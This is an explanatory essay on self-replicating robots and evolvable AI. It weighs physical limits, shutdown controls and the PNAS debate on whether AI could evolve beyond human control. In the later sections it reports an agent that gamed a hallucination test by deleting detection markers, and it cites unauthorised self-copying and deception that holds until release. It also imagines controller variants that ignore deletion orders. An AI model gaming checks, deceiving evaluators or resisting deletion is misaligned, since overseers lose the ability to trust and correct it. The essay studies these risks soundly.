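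Robots might find a way to reproduce outside the centre, though Eiben and colleagues consider this very unlikely. They see a more realistic risk that robots would stop sharing data about their activities, and suggest fitting each robot with a recorder like those in aircraft. The robots' built-in values could also change over generations, so the centre would have to check them in every new robot.

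Human feelings could also undermine the controls. People might give robots with large eyes or appealing sounds extra energy or more chances to reproduce, and might hesitate to switch them off. Some might come to see the robots as a form of life and shutting down their evolution as killing.

The emotional route seems the easiest for selection to take. Hiding data would spread only if it helped robots leave more offspring, and a well-run centre could refuse to copy any robot with missing records. Charm needs no technical skill and could spread through ordinary breeding. If people choose the parents and slightly favour the ones they like, each generation will be a little more likeable than the last, even if nobody intends it.

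The planned uses of evolving robots may be a greater threat to the switch. Eiben has other planets in mind, where a fabricator might make its raw materials from local soil and gases. In Digital Trends' *self replicating robots in space*, Winfield says the idea is to land "a bunch of RoboFabs" there instead of a bunch of robots. Nobody would be nearby to shut the fabricators down by hand, and if they used local materials, people on Earth would be less able to stop production by withholding supplies.

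On Earth, the need for speed is also a reason to have more than one fabricator, since the simplest way to cut 501 days to five is to use a hundred. Eiben and colleagues would accept a few reproduction centres, and one owner could still connect a hundred fabricators to a single off switch. But if a hundred competing companies had one each, stopping production would require all of them to agree, or a government able to force them.

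## Machines that copy themselves: parts, energy and heat

Shutting down a central fabricator stops robots from multiplying only if they cannot build one another. Researchers have made a few machines that can do part of the work of building another, always from parts or living cells that people supplied. Engineers have estimated how fast machines could multiply if they made everything themselves.

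### Robots assembled from ready-made modules

In 2005 a Cornell University group led by Hod Lipson, one of the makers of GOLEM, demonstrated a robot that assembled a copy of itself. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes the robot, a stack of identical cubes called Molecubes. Each fist-sized cube had two plastic halves that swivelled against each other, so a stack could bend over, pick up a loose cube and set it down nearby. *New Robot Reproduces on Its Own* (Owen, 2005) reports that a four-cube robot copied itself in two and a half minutes and a three-cube robot in just over a minute.

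At that pace one robot would become about 17 million in an hour. But each copy used four cubes, and copying stopped when people stopped putting out more. The robots also drew their electricity from contacts in the table top, as The Engineer reported, so they could not work anywhere else. Every cube already contained a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets, according to the journalist Peter Weiss, so the two and a half minutes cover only the final assembly.

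The mathematician John von Neumann, who founded the theory of self-copying machines, recognized that self-copying becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982) gives the extreme case of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. Lipson told The Engineer that self-replication is a continuum rather than a yes-or-no property.

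Lipson's later group at Columbia University worked on robots that pick up parts as they go. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built motorised bars called Truss Links, which stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres and have a magnet at each end. A single bar can only crawl back and forth. In the main experiment, six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then joined together. The merged shape crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two thirds faster downhill.

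This was growth, but another experiment came closer to copying. A seven-bar robot stood on a raised platform, reached down through a slot and lifted a flat arrangement of six bars until they could close into a new tetrahedron. The new robot crawled away after about ten minutes, but it lacked a walking stick, so it was not quite a copy of its helper.

People supplied all the bars with their batteries charged, and the materials for each bar cost over $200. An operator also steered every physical experiment from a keyboard. Folding the first tetrahedron took dozens of attempts, as the researchers kept adjusting the course. Once they had settled on a set-up, the lifting method worked three times in ten. Most failures came from operator errors, low batteries or lost wireless connections. In 2,000 simulated runs with random commands, no tetrahedron formed within the 20 minutes allowed. Each copy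 therefore depended on human steering as much as on human-made parts. Better software could probably replace the steering long before robots like these could make their own motors.

Robots built from Truss Links can also replace worn parts. When one bar's battery ran low, the bar let go and rolled away, and the robot picked up another bar it had found. Wyder and colleagues count other robots as a legitimate source of parts. A population of these robots could not outgrow its stock of bars, but one design could spread by dismantling others, so selection could continue without any new material.

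### Clusters of frog cells

Living cells need no motors or chips, because they build their own machinery. *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments with xenobots, which are clusters of about 3,000 frog embryo cells that swim using hair-like cilia on their surface. The researchers put 12 clusters in a dish with about 60,000 loose cells, and overnight the clusters pushed some of these cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells stuck together and developed into new swimming clusters over about five days. No offspring formed when the dish held only loose cells.

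The researchers then moved the 12 largest offspring to a dish of fresh cells. Each round took a week. In four of five trials copying lasted for one round, and in the fifth it lasted for two. The offspring became smaller and fewer each time, until they were too small to swim. This happened because the clusters were poor at gathering cells, not because cells were scarce. The 60,000 cells available would have been enough for 20 clusters of the original size, and tripling the density of loose cells did not make the offspring noticeably larger.

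To find a better shape, the researchers used an evolutionary algorithm that scored simulated clusters by how many rounds of copying they achieved. Each search ran for 48 hours on eight graphics processors. The best shape the team could make by hand was a C, which caught loose cells in its opening and carried them along. The researchers cut real clusters into this shape with forceps and a fine hot wire. In three trials, copying lasted two, three and four rounds. A fungal infection ended the two-round trial.

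The offspring were ordinary round clusters and did not inherit the C shape, but they were larger than usual, which kept the copying going for longer.

Kriegman and colleagues point out that a frog can lay thousands of eggs a day and that frogs themselves reproduce, so the supply of cells could grow along with the number of clusters. But people would have to keep the frogs, take the embryos apart and change the water. The clusters do not feed, and they fall apart after 10 to 14 days, when the energy stored in the egg runs out.

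### Why 99 per cent closure can fall short

None of these systems made its own parts, so all of them had very little closure. NASA's report sets out milestones for increasing it. The first is a machine that copies itself from finished parts and subassemblies, which the Molecubes achieved. Later milestones require copying from feedstock such as metal bars, and then from raw materials such as soil.

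Freitas and Zachary (1981), who described NASA's design for a self-copying factory, divide closure into matter, energy and information. A machine must be able to make its parts, power the work and direct it. The Truss Links lacked information closure because they relied on an operator at a keyboard to direct them. For matter closure, a system must be able to make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough.

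Filling a gap can open new ones. If a factory cannot make ball bearings, its designers can add a bearing machine, but the factory must then be able to make the parts of that machine too. Suppose each part in the original design requires *r* new parts on average, each of those requires another *r*, and so on. The total number of parts is then

original parts × (1 + *r* + *r*² + ...) = original parts / (1 − *r*)

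If *r* is 0.5, the factory must double in size before it can copy itself completely. If *r* is 0.9, it must grow tenfold, and if *r* is 1 or more, the list of parts never ends. Industry on Earth as a whole does close, because its machines already make all its machines. Freitas and Zachary say that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

Closure by mass can hide a severe shortage. For each chemical element, Freitas and Zachary calculate how much soil a factory must process to make one kilogram of itself:

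*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

Here *O* is the element's share of the factory's mass, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the chemical plant extracts. If an element makes up 1 per cent of the factory and 0.01 per cent of the soil, and the plant can extract half of it, *R* is 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.0001), or 200 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. If the plant processes only 20 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, it gets a tenth of the element it needs. With every other element in full supply, closure by mass is still 99.1 per cent, but the factory can make only one complete copy for every ten that the other materials would allow.

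The missing 1 per cent is likely to be the hardest part to make. A furnace and a few machine tools can produce a robot's frame, but its chips require extremely pure chemicals and equipment far more precise than the robot itself. A fully closed system would have to copy all of that equipment. Motors are easier, but they still need magnets, insulated wire and good bearings. Freitas and Zachary call the parts a system must import "vitamin parts", because it needs them only in small amounts. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that factories could supply 90 to 96 per cent of their own needs, with the rest coming from Earth.

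### When one part arrives at a fixed rate

A small import can stop exponential growth just as effectively as a large one. Imagine a robot that can build a copy of itself in a month from local materials, except for one set of chips. A supplier delivers 100 sets a month, and the robots can store any they do not need yet. After *t* months the number of robots is at most

*N* = the smaller of 2ᵗ and 1 + 100*t*

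because the population cannot exceed the first robot plus one for each set delivered.

| Month | Robots with unlimited chips | Robots with 100 chip sets a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 |
| 9 | 512 | 512 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,001 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1,201 |
| 24 | 16.8 million | 2,401 |

For nine months the shortage has no effect. From the tenth month the population grows by 100 a month, so doubling the 2,401 robots of month 24 would take another two years. Robots that could copy themselves in a day would reach that rate sooner but could not exceed it. The result is also the same whether the chips make up 1 per cent of the robot's weight or half of it.

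The calculation also shows how the limit could fail. With a million chip sets already in a warehouse, the robots would keep doubling until there were about a million of them, in month 20. Taking chips from existing machines would have the same effect. If the chip supply grows, as it does when the robot industry expands, the population can grow too, and in the long run it grows at the same rate as the supply, however fast each robot can copy itself.

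People could use such a part to control a robot population only if they watched stocks as well as deliveries and acted early. During the first nine months, no one could tell from the population's growth that the robots depended on anything scarce.

### A factory that grows on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory that would land on the Moon and build more of itself from lunar soil. It would start as a "seed" of 100 tonnes, roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. Mining robots would dig the soil, and a chemical plant would use acid to separate out its elements. Other sections would cast, machine and assemble parts. Paving robots would use focused sunlight to melt soil into slabs for the floor. Unpacking everything into a circle 120 metres across would take a year. The seed would then make 100 tonnes of its own components each year, enough for one copy.

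Freitas and Zachary explain that the group assumed the one-year copying time as a trial value and chose the seed's mass partly to suit the rockets NASA could expect to have. The group then estimated what equipment and power such a seed would need. Freitas and Zachary call the figures crude estimates, meant to show that the idea is possible in principle.

The energy estimate is the least certain part. The seed would need between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts, nominally 1.7, and a canopy of solar cells over the whole site would supply it. A circle 120 metres across receives about 15 megawatts of sunlight when the Sun is overhead. Cells with an efficiency of 11 per cent could turn that into 1.7 megawatts of power, but producing 11.5 would take an efficiency of 75 per cent, well beyond any existing solar cell. If a copy needed 11.5 megawatts for a year and the canopy supplied 1.7, copying would take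 nearly seven years. The two-week lunar night would make it take longer unless the factory could store enough energy.

Even the nominal figure is high by the standards of ordinary manufacturing. Running at 1.7 megawatts for a year uses about 540 megajoules for each kilogram of new factory, compared with about 220 megajoules of primary energy per kilogram to manufacture Schneider Electric's small robot arm.

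Freitas and Zachary forecast that the factory could produce about a million tonnes a year after ten years, and more than 4 billion after 18. Simple doubling would give far less. With a year for unpacking and then one doubling a year, there would be 512 seeds after ten years, making about 51,000 tonnes a year, and after 18 years they would make about 13 million. The larger forecasts assume that every finished machine immediately helps to build the next copy, so that *N* seeds working together need only 1/*N* of a year for it. The time to reach *N* seeds is then

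*T* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*N*

years. The factory grows about 2.7-fold a year, and ten years bring it to some 12,000 seeds. This requires machines and materials to move freely around a site that keeps getting larger.

Lack of space could also slow replication. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, explain that units packed together on flat ground soon surround one another. Hexagonal units can double for only five generations. After that, only the units at the edge have room to make copies. Since the edge lengthens more slowly than the area grows, the population then grows with the square of time. Starting at many separate sites delays this, and Freitas and Zachary suggest that supply routes through the factory could keep the inner units working.

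Imports from Earth would be a harder limit to overcome. If the factory achieved the 90 to 96 per cent closure of the earlier studies, each new seed would need 4 to 10 tonnes of vitamin parts. A thousand seeds, each copying itself once a year, would need 4,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year, or 160 to 400 Apollo-sized deliveries. One such delivery a year would support between two and six new seeds.

People on Earth could also withhold instructions. NASA's group intended the factory to accept new designs by remote control, and it considered having human operators run the machines directly. Some later designs for self-copying machines use a "broadcast architecture", in which the machines carry no complete instructions and stop working when the signal stops. Withholding instructions takes very little effort and works at once, whereas a factory cut off from shipments still has its stored parts. But it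 works only if people are the only source of instructions, so it would fail if an AI system could design and direct the machines itself.

### Replicators that consume the biosphere

The most extreme estimate of self-copying speed is for machines that nobody has built. In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that robots the size of bacteria might turn living things into more robots, a scenario known as "gray goo". Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated that the simplest such replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. At that rate, if nothing else slowed them down, one replicator and its descendants could use up all the carbon in living things in a little over two hours.

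Travel time and scarce elements would slow the spread of replicators. Replicators that drifted on the wind would need about a month to spread around the world from one place, though releasing them at a million well-spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes. Sulphur makes up between 3.65 and 7.98 per cent of the mass in existing designs for molecular machines, but only 0.197 per cent of living matter similar in composition to the human body. A replicator consuming such matter would have to process 19 to 41 times its own mass to get enough sulphur, which would slow copying by the same factor. A better design might need less sulphur, which would weaken this limit.

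Freitas regarded waste heat as the more restrictive limit. He assumed that building each kilogram of replicator would release about 100 megajoules. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more into space, so faster copying means a hotter planet. For a given surface temperature *T*, in kelvin, the shortest possible time for the last round of copying is

time = heat released / (2.8 × 10⁷ × *T*⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

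The first term in the brackets is the power the Earth radiates, in watts, and the second is the power it absorbs from the Sun. The two balance at 281 kelvin. At 285 kelvin, 4 degrees warmer, the Earth can radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it absorbs. Freitas concluded that consuming the biosphere with this much warming would take about 20 months, and he thought satellites would detect the warming immediately.

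His figure seems about four times too long. The times in his table correspond to 100 megajoules per kilogram of living matter, or 5 × 10²³ joules in total. But he also says that the available carbon limits the replicators to 23 per cent of the mass of living matter, so building all of them would release only about 1.2 × 10²³ joules.

| Warming of the Earth's surface | Freitas's minimum time | Time for the heat from building the replicators alone |
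|---|---|---|
| 4°C | about 20 months | about 4½ months |
| 19°C | about 4 months | about 4 weeks |
| 92°C (water boils) | about 2 weeks | about 4 days |

In either case, replicators must still copy slowly to avoid detection. How slowly depends heavily on their efficiency. Drexler thought that molecular machines might in theory release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, a thousandth as much, which would shorten all the times by a factor of a thousand. Freitas knew of no design that could do this.

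Heat also does not slow the early stages. If the planet could warm by 19 degrees, replicators with a copying time of 100 seconds would reach 50 million tonnes before heat limited them. That is only 0.001 per cent of the mass of living things, but still a very large number of machines to remove.

In another of Freitas's scenarios, exponential growth leaves little time for warning. Solar-powered replicators floating in the air would multiply until they blocked the sunlight that powered them. After that, they would receive energy at a fixed rate, so their numbers would grow linearly, as the robots' did with 100 chip sets a month. A population starting from a single replicator would block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after 2.0 days, so instruments that detected the first 1 per cent would give about three and a half hours' warning. Freitas hoped that monitors able to pick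 out individual replicators could detect them much earlier.

Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would give enough warning in every case he examined. Stopping the replicators would still be difficult, because his proposed defences rely on fleets of equally advanced nanorobots, built and deployed beforehand. Lorrey (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, quotes an early reader who found the 20-month scenario implausible and expected faster growth. Selection supports this objection, because if some replicators grew slowly to avoid detection and others did not, the faster ones would soon outnumber them. Only a population that copied its restraint perfectly could stay hidden. Evolving replicators would therefore probably be easier to notice than ones designed for stealth, but harder to outpace.

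For robots of ordinary size, the planet's heat limit is remote. At 4 degrees of warming, the Earth could shed an extra 10¹⁶ watts, more than 500 times the world's energy use in 2010. Robots would run short of chips, motors or electricity long before producing that much heat, although an individual factory could overheat much sooner than the planet.

Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on building self-copying machines that forage for their own materials, but wanted simulations to continue. The Truss Links do not meet his definition because they need an operator and cannot recharge themselves. Removing both limits is a natural goal for further research on robots that maintain themselves.

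### Copies that do not adapt

Machines can copy themselves quickly without evolving. Eiben and colleagues point out in *Robot Evolution* that the Molecubes had no genotype and every copy was identical, so selection had no variation to act on. A million identical robots may use up a supply of metal, but an obstacle that stops one of them, such as a locked door, will stop them all.

The frog-cell clusters varied, and the researchers selected the largest in each generation. But no cluster could pass on its shape, so evolution took place only in the simulator, and people then formed real clusters by hand to match the result.

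In von Neumann's design for a self-copying machine, heredity depends on a tape of instructions. The machine follows the tape to build a new body from spare parts, then copies the tape into it. A mistake in copying the tape passes to every descendant, while a mistake in the body affects only one machine, because the next generation is built from the tape. If a copying mistake makes the machine copy itself faster or more reliably, it will spread. According to NASA's report, von Neumann hardly addressed whether such a line of machines could improve.

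Engineers can therefore suppress evolution without slowing the copying. Software can compare each new tape with a master version and reject any that differ, which would be much cheaper than limiting the supply of a vital part. This works only while every machine makes the check, since a machine that skips it can produce copies that skip it too. The check also doesn't protect against deliberate design changes. NASA's group wanted to improve its factory between generations by sending new plans, and a population that copies quickly would quickly put a new plan into use, regardless of who wrote it.

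When copies do vary, a shortage of a part limits population growth but also favors robots that need less of that part or can do without it. If 100 chip sets arrive each month, the population can grow only linearly. But a design that needs half a set can produce twice as many offspring from the same delivery, and one that can use chips from discarded phones can escape the limit altogether.

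## Selection on software in machines that already exist

A controller needs no new chips if it can take over an existing robot. It replaces the old controller and drives the same motors, so the population of controllers changes without any new hardware. If robots copy successful controllers more often than unsuccessful ones, with occasional changes to the copies, the controllers evolve while the robots' bodies stay the same.

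### Robots that exchange controllers

Researchers have studied this process, which they call embodied evolution, since about 2000. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018), in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, explain that no central program picks the parents. The robots do it themselves, while they carry out their ordinary tasks. Each robot repeats the same steps:

1. It runs its current controller and keeps its own score, such as the number of objects it has collected.
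2. When another robot comes close enough, the two exchange the genotypes of their controllers over a short-range wireless link, often with their scores, and store what they receive.
3. After a fixed time, when its energy runs out, or when a promising genotype arrives, the robot picks parents from its store, mutates or recombines them, and hands control to the offspring.

In one of the field's first experiments, Watson, Ficici and their colleagues used eight real robots that had to steer towards a light. Each robot held one genotype and exchanged it with robots nearby. Controllers had no fixed lifespan. A robot changed its controller when it received a promising genotype, so good controllers could spread by replacing worse ones. If each controller ran for a minute, eight robots could try 480 controllers in an hour. At ten robots a week, RoboFab would need 48 weeks to build 480 bodies.

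Embodied evolution also avoids the reality gap, because the controllers evolve in the place where they have to work. But the tests are noisy because each one starts where the last one ended, so a new controller may begin in a corner where the previous one got stuck. Some systems retest controllers that seem good to check their scores. Researchers have since simulated populations of up to 4,000 robots, but Bredeche and colleagues say the tasks so far, such as foraging and surveillance, have been too simple to be of much practical interest.

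A controller's score only partly determines how widely it spreads. Suppose a robot with one controller collects ten objects an hour and meets two other robots, while a robot with another controller collects five objects and meets six robots. If robots choose parents at random from the genotypes they receive, the worse collector's controller spreads three times as fast. Bredeche and Jean-Marc Montanier ran experiments with no task at all, and the robots still evolved behaviour that kept them running. People can influence this kind of selection, for example by changing how easily robots transmit their genotypes, but they can't shut down a central fabricator as they could in ARE.

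### Eighty seconds instead of twelve hours

Large modern controllers take longer to send than the small ones in these experiments, but not much longer. A 10-gigabyte file takes 80 seconds to send over a link of 1 gigabit per second. Building a robot takes about 540 times as long, based on Eiben's rough figure of 12 hours.

The difference is larger for a whole fleet, because every robot that has the file can pass it on. If each copy takes 80 seconds, the number of robots with the new controller doubles every 80 seconds, and 14 doublings, which take about 19 minutes, are enough for 10,000 robots. This assumes that every pair of robots has its own fast link. A single server sending the file to one robot at a time would need about nine days.

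| | New bodies | New controllers |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 12 hours | 80 seconds |
| Replacing a fleet of 10,000 | 50 days with 100 fabricators | About 19 minutes |
| 1,000 generations with a one-minute test | About 500 days | About 39 hours |
| 1,000 generations with a one-day test | About 4 years | About 2.7 years |

In the last row, the test lasts a day and building a new body adds 12 hours, so a generation takes 36 hours instead of 24. Fast copying greatly speeds up selection only when a short test is enough to tell good controllers from bad ones.

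Existing robots can shorten the test by sharing it. Suppose the current controller fails at 1 per cent of its tasks and a new one at 0.5 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the number of tasks each controller must attempt is roughly

7.8 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates. This comes to about 4,700 tasks each. A single robot that does ten tasks an hour would need 39 days without a break. A fleet of 10,000 would need about six minutes, with nearly every robot doing the task once.

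Rare failures take much longer to find. To be 95 per cent confident that a controller causes an accident in fewer than one task in a million, the owner must see about 3 million tasks without an accident. The whole fleet would need 30 hours to complete that many tasks, but the controller could spread to every robot in 19 minutes. The hardware allows an owner to send out the file before testing is finished, whereas a breeder of robot bodies has to wait for them to be built.

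### Fleets that learn

A company with many robots can collect their records, train a new controller centrally and send it to all of them, so the robots don't need to exchange anything with each other. This is closer to directed design than to evolution. It becomes selection if the company sends different versions to different robots, keeps the one that does best and derives the next versions from it.

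Some manufacturers use the language of evolution. TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* reported in October 2026, citing the *South China Morning Post*, that the Chinese robot maker Unitree was developing an AI system to let its humanoids improve without input from human engineers. This is a second-hand report of a system in development, so "self-evolving" describes an aim and isn't evidence that a fleet already improves this way. A robot that practises until it stops dropping cups is learning rather than evolving. Even if every robot in a fleet then received the improved controller, people might still choose the tasks, approve the release and be able to reverse it.

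### What the existing hardware still limits

The processor in each robot limits which controllers it can run. If a controller has to read its whole 10-gigabyte network from memory for every decision, and the processor can read 200 gigabytes a second, the robot can make at most 20 decisions a second. That may be enough to sort parcels but too slow to recover from a stumble. A distant data centre could do some of the computing, but then the robot would depend on a connection that people can cut.

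Faster processors usually need more power. A processor drawing 1 kilowatt would empty a humanoid's 3-kilowatt-hour battery in three hours even if the robot never moved. Selection on software can reduce this drain by favouring controllers that need less computing, but it cannot enlarge the battery.

The number of robots limits how many tests can run at once, and that number falls unless somebody repairs or replaces them. If 5 per cent of a fleet breaks down permanently each month, 10,000 robots become about 4,900 after 14 months and about 460 after five years. An abandoned population would therefore die out slowly. A thousand generations with one-minute tests take less than two days, so the software could change a great deal before many robots failed.

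Finally, a robot's body limits what any controller can make it do. DyRET's evolution soon levelled off with only its gait and leg lengths to change, and no software can make a wheeled warehouse robot climb a ladder. This limit is looser for general-purpose bodies than for simple ones. A humanoid with good hands can use tools, vehicles and keyboards made for people, so selection can act on a far larger range of behaviour.

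### Inheriting what a parent has learned

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution, which they call "evolvable AI", might soon emerge. They think evolvable AI could evolve much faster than living things, for reasons that apply directly to robot controllers.

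Software can inherit acquired traits. If a robot learns to open a heavy door, its controller can pass on the altered weights, whereas a child does not inherit skills its parents learned. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* explains that a language model can also search public code for useful functions, much as one bacterium picks up a resistance gene from another. A robot that needs to recognise stairs could copy a program that already does so. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds that such systems could improve themselves by design, without waiting for beneficial mutations to arise by chance.

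Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, estimate how much difference this could make with a simple model. In each generation one of two actions succeeds, and individuals that chose the other leave no offspring. If action A succeeds with probability *p*, a line of descent grows fastest when a fraction *p* of its members choose A. If a fraction *f* choose it instead, the loss in growth per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

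*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)]

Lo and Zhao suppose that *p* suddenly changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way, and the rest still follow the old one, which gives them a loss of 0.081. Lo and Zhao then simulate how many generations the population needs to remove 99 per cent of its loss.

| Kind of evolution | How the population improves | Generations needed |
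|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The well-adapted minority outgrows the rest | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Learning also closes a tenth of the remaining gap each generation, and offspring inherit the result | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Before learning, the agent also tries a change that closes up to half the gap | 6.2 |

If the agent tries ten changes per generation and keeps the best, it needs only 3.9 generations.

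These figures follow from the assumptions and do not measure any real AI system. Closing a tenth of the remaining gap 22 times closes about 90 per cent of it, which removes about 99 per cent of the loss because the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap. In this version of the model, learning and search always move in the right direction, which is not guaranteed in real robots. But the ranking is plausible wherever learning works reasonably well, and it weakens any estimate of speed that assumes random mutation. If each generation needs a one-day test, 145 generations take almost five months and six take less than a week.

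### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe two settings in which AI could evolve. In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In the ecosystem scenario, variants compete in an open environment, and those that spread or survive best become more common, whether or not anyone wants them to. They consider the ecosystem scenario more dangerous. One of their examples is Tierra, where parasites evolved among self-copying programs without any set goal.

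Robots can fall into either category. A fleet whose owner tests and releases every controller fits the breeder scenario. Montanier and Bredeche's robots that were given no task were closer to a small ecosystem, although people had written the rules for exchanging genotypes and could switch everything off.

The PNAS paper's abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, lists AI-written code for robots among the developments that push AI towards open-ended evolution. However, the danger that Müller and his co-authors describe does not depend on robots. According to The Brighter Side of News, they point out that the rabies virus alters the behaviour of mammals far more intelligent than itself, so an AI system might manipulate people without having hands. They also say that AI has not crossed the threshold of self-maintenance, because people still maintain it. For a robot population,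 maintenance means electricity, repairs and spare parts. According to the press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, efficient self-copying systems would also eventually divert resources that people need to survive. Software that spreads only among existing robots takes over those robots and their computing power, but it needs little new material.

Breeding is not completely safe either, in their view. Farmers have selected cattle for milk and maize for large cobs, traits that don't help them escape, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might. Imperfect control also favours variants that evade it. Suppose a company orders 10,000 robots to delete an unwanted controller, but 1 per cent of the copies have a change that makes them ignore the order. If the cleaned robots still accept controllers from their neighbours, the 100 remaining copies could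 take over the whole fleet again in seven doublings, or just over nine minutes, and every copy would then ignore the order.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and in a PNAS commentary, that people still control how AI systems reproduce. As Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* explains, he and the philosopher Simon Friederich compare AI development to domestication. The more intelligent planning directs the process, the less Darwinian it is and the less reason there is to expect selfish traits. AI companies and their customers mostly want obedient, helpful products. Boudry accepts that AI systems reproducing in the wild without supervision would be dangerous, but he thinks present methods are nowhere near producing such systems.

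He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to escape. His example is chess programs, which developers have made stronger for decades without making them harder to control. This is weaker evidence about robots than it seems, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, and no move affects whether anyone copies or deletes the program. A robot's controller acts in the physical world, where its actions could affect its owner, its charger and its off switch.

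The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people select. Müller and his co-authors say that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so hobbyists, companies and criminals all influence what spreads, and the result resembles an ecosystem. Boudry answers that thousands of breeders produced the different kinds of dogs, and nobody calls that blind evolution. If a criminal breeds an AI system for attacks, the harm comes from the criminal's intentions. This distinction helps explain where harmful traits come from, but it is less reassuring about control, because a thousand breeders with conflicting aims may be unable to stop the process even if each chooses deliberately.

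In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour alone, and that behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. They also argue that deception could give AI systems influence over people, and they cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. They want regulation before the danger is certain because the harm might be irreversible.

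Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that precaution can also do harm, such as the deaths from air pollution that more nuclear power would have prevented. He adds that dog breeders always judged by behaviour and appearance, and knew nothing about genes. That is true, but a breeder's mistake produces one bad litter, while an owner who misjudges a controller can copy its fault into 10,000 robots within minutes, before a one-in-a-million failure has had time to appear. *Evolving AI* (2026), a commentary on the original PNAS paper, also raises the possibility that a deceptive system would behave well until its release.

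Boudry's confidence rests partly on how long selection would take. He expects a drive for self-preservation to arise only if someone programs it or after thousands of generations of blind selection, and elsewhere he speaks of millions of rounds. A million generations would take almost 1,400 years if each needed a new body, but about four and a half years if each needed only 80 seconds of copying and a one-minute test. Selection for long-term survival would be slower, since the advantage of a controller that avoids deletion for a month shows up only over months. Even so, the need for many generations is a much weaker safeguard against selection on software than against selection on bodies.

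Both sides would ban the release of self-copying AI agents, so their dispute is mainly about how near the danger is. Boudry expects some agents to escape eventually, by accident or malice, and a long arms race to follow, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Robots would give the defenders an extra advantage, because people can remove a battery or lock a charging station. But the defenders would have to reach every infected machine, and some could move.

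### Who sets the criteria in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that rewrites its own code, is a useful test of Boudry's claim. It keeps an archive of AI agents that write software. It picks one, has a language model produce an altered version, tests that version on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it is useful. Because the agents' skill is programming, a better agent may also be better at producing the next generation. Müller and his co-authors see the system as a step towards the ecosystem scenario.

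The two tests are SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a collection of coding challenges. Boudry points out that people chose them. An agent's results largely determine whether it has offspring, and none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment. Boudry is right that this makes the experiment a breeding programme. It may speed itself up, but people can stop it, so it does not meet the definition of runaway selection.

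The researchers chose the test, but that did not give them full control over what they selected. Lo and Zhao report that one descendant got a perfect score on a test for hallucinated tool use, in which an agent reports using a tool it never used. It did so by removing the markers the evaluation used to detect the problem, without fixing the problem.

Lo and Zhao extend their model to cover such mistakes. If the best behaviour is 0.6 but the evaluator rewards 0.7, the agents approach 0.7 as fast as they would have approached 0.6, and trying more changes only gets them there sooner. With the earlier settings, the loss measured by the evaluator would fall by 99 per cent after about six generations, but an actual loss of about 0.023 per generation would remain. Individuals that still behaved correctly would outgrow the others, but if they began as one in 10,000, they would need roughly 400 generations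 to become half the population. In a robot fleet, accidents and lost customers could provide this slower correction if they influenced which controllers the owner kept.

Selection can also change a trait that nobody is measuring. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to 20 AI agents that used the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the model's standing instructions. Each agent earned 100 units of currency per answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for each token (piece of text) it produced. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent with an altered copy of a successful agent's prompt replaced it.

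After 25 rounds, average output had fallen from 309 to 160 tokens, and accuracy from 37 to 10 per cent. The agents had stopped working through the problems, although no rule rewarded wrong answers and no agent knew the rules. When the researchers instead deducted 500 units for each wrong answer and nothing for tokens, accuracy rose to 94 per cent. In a third set of runs, with random replacement and no selection, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant. Altering the prompts therefore does not explain the fall.

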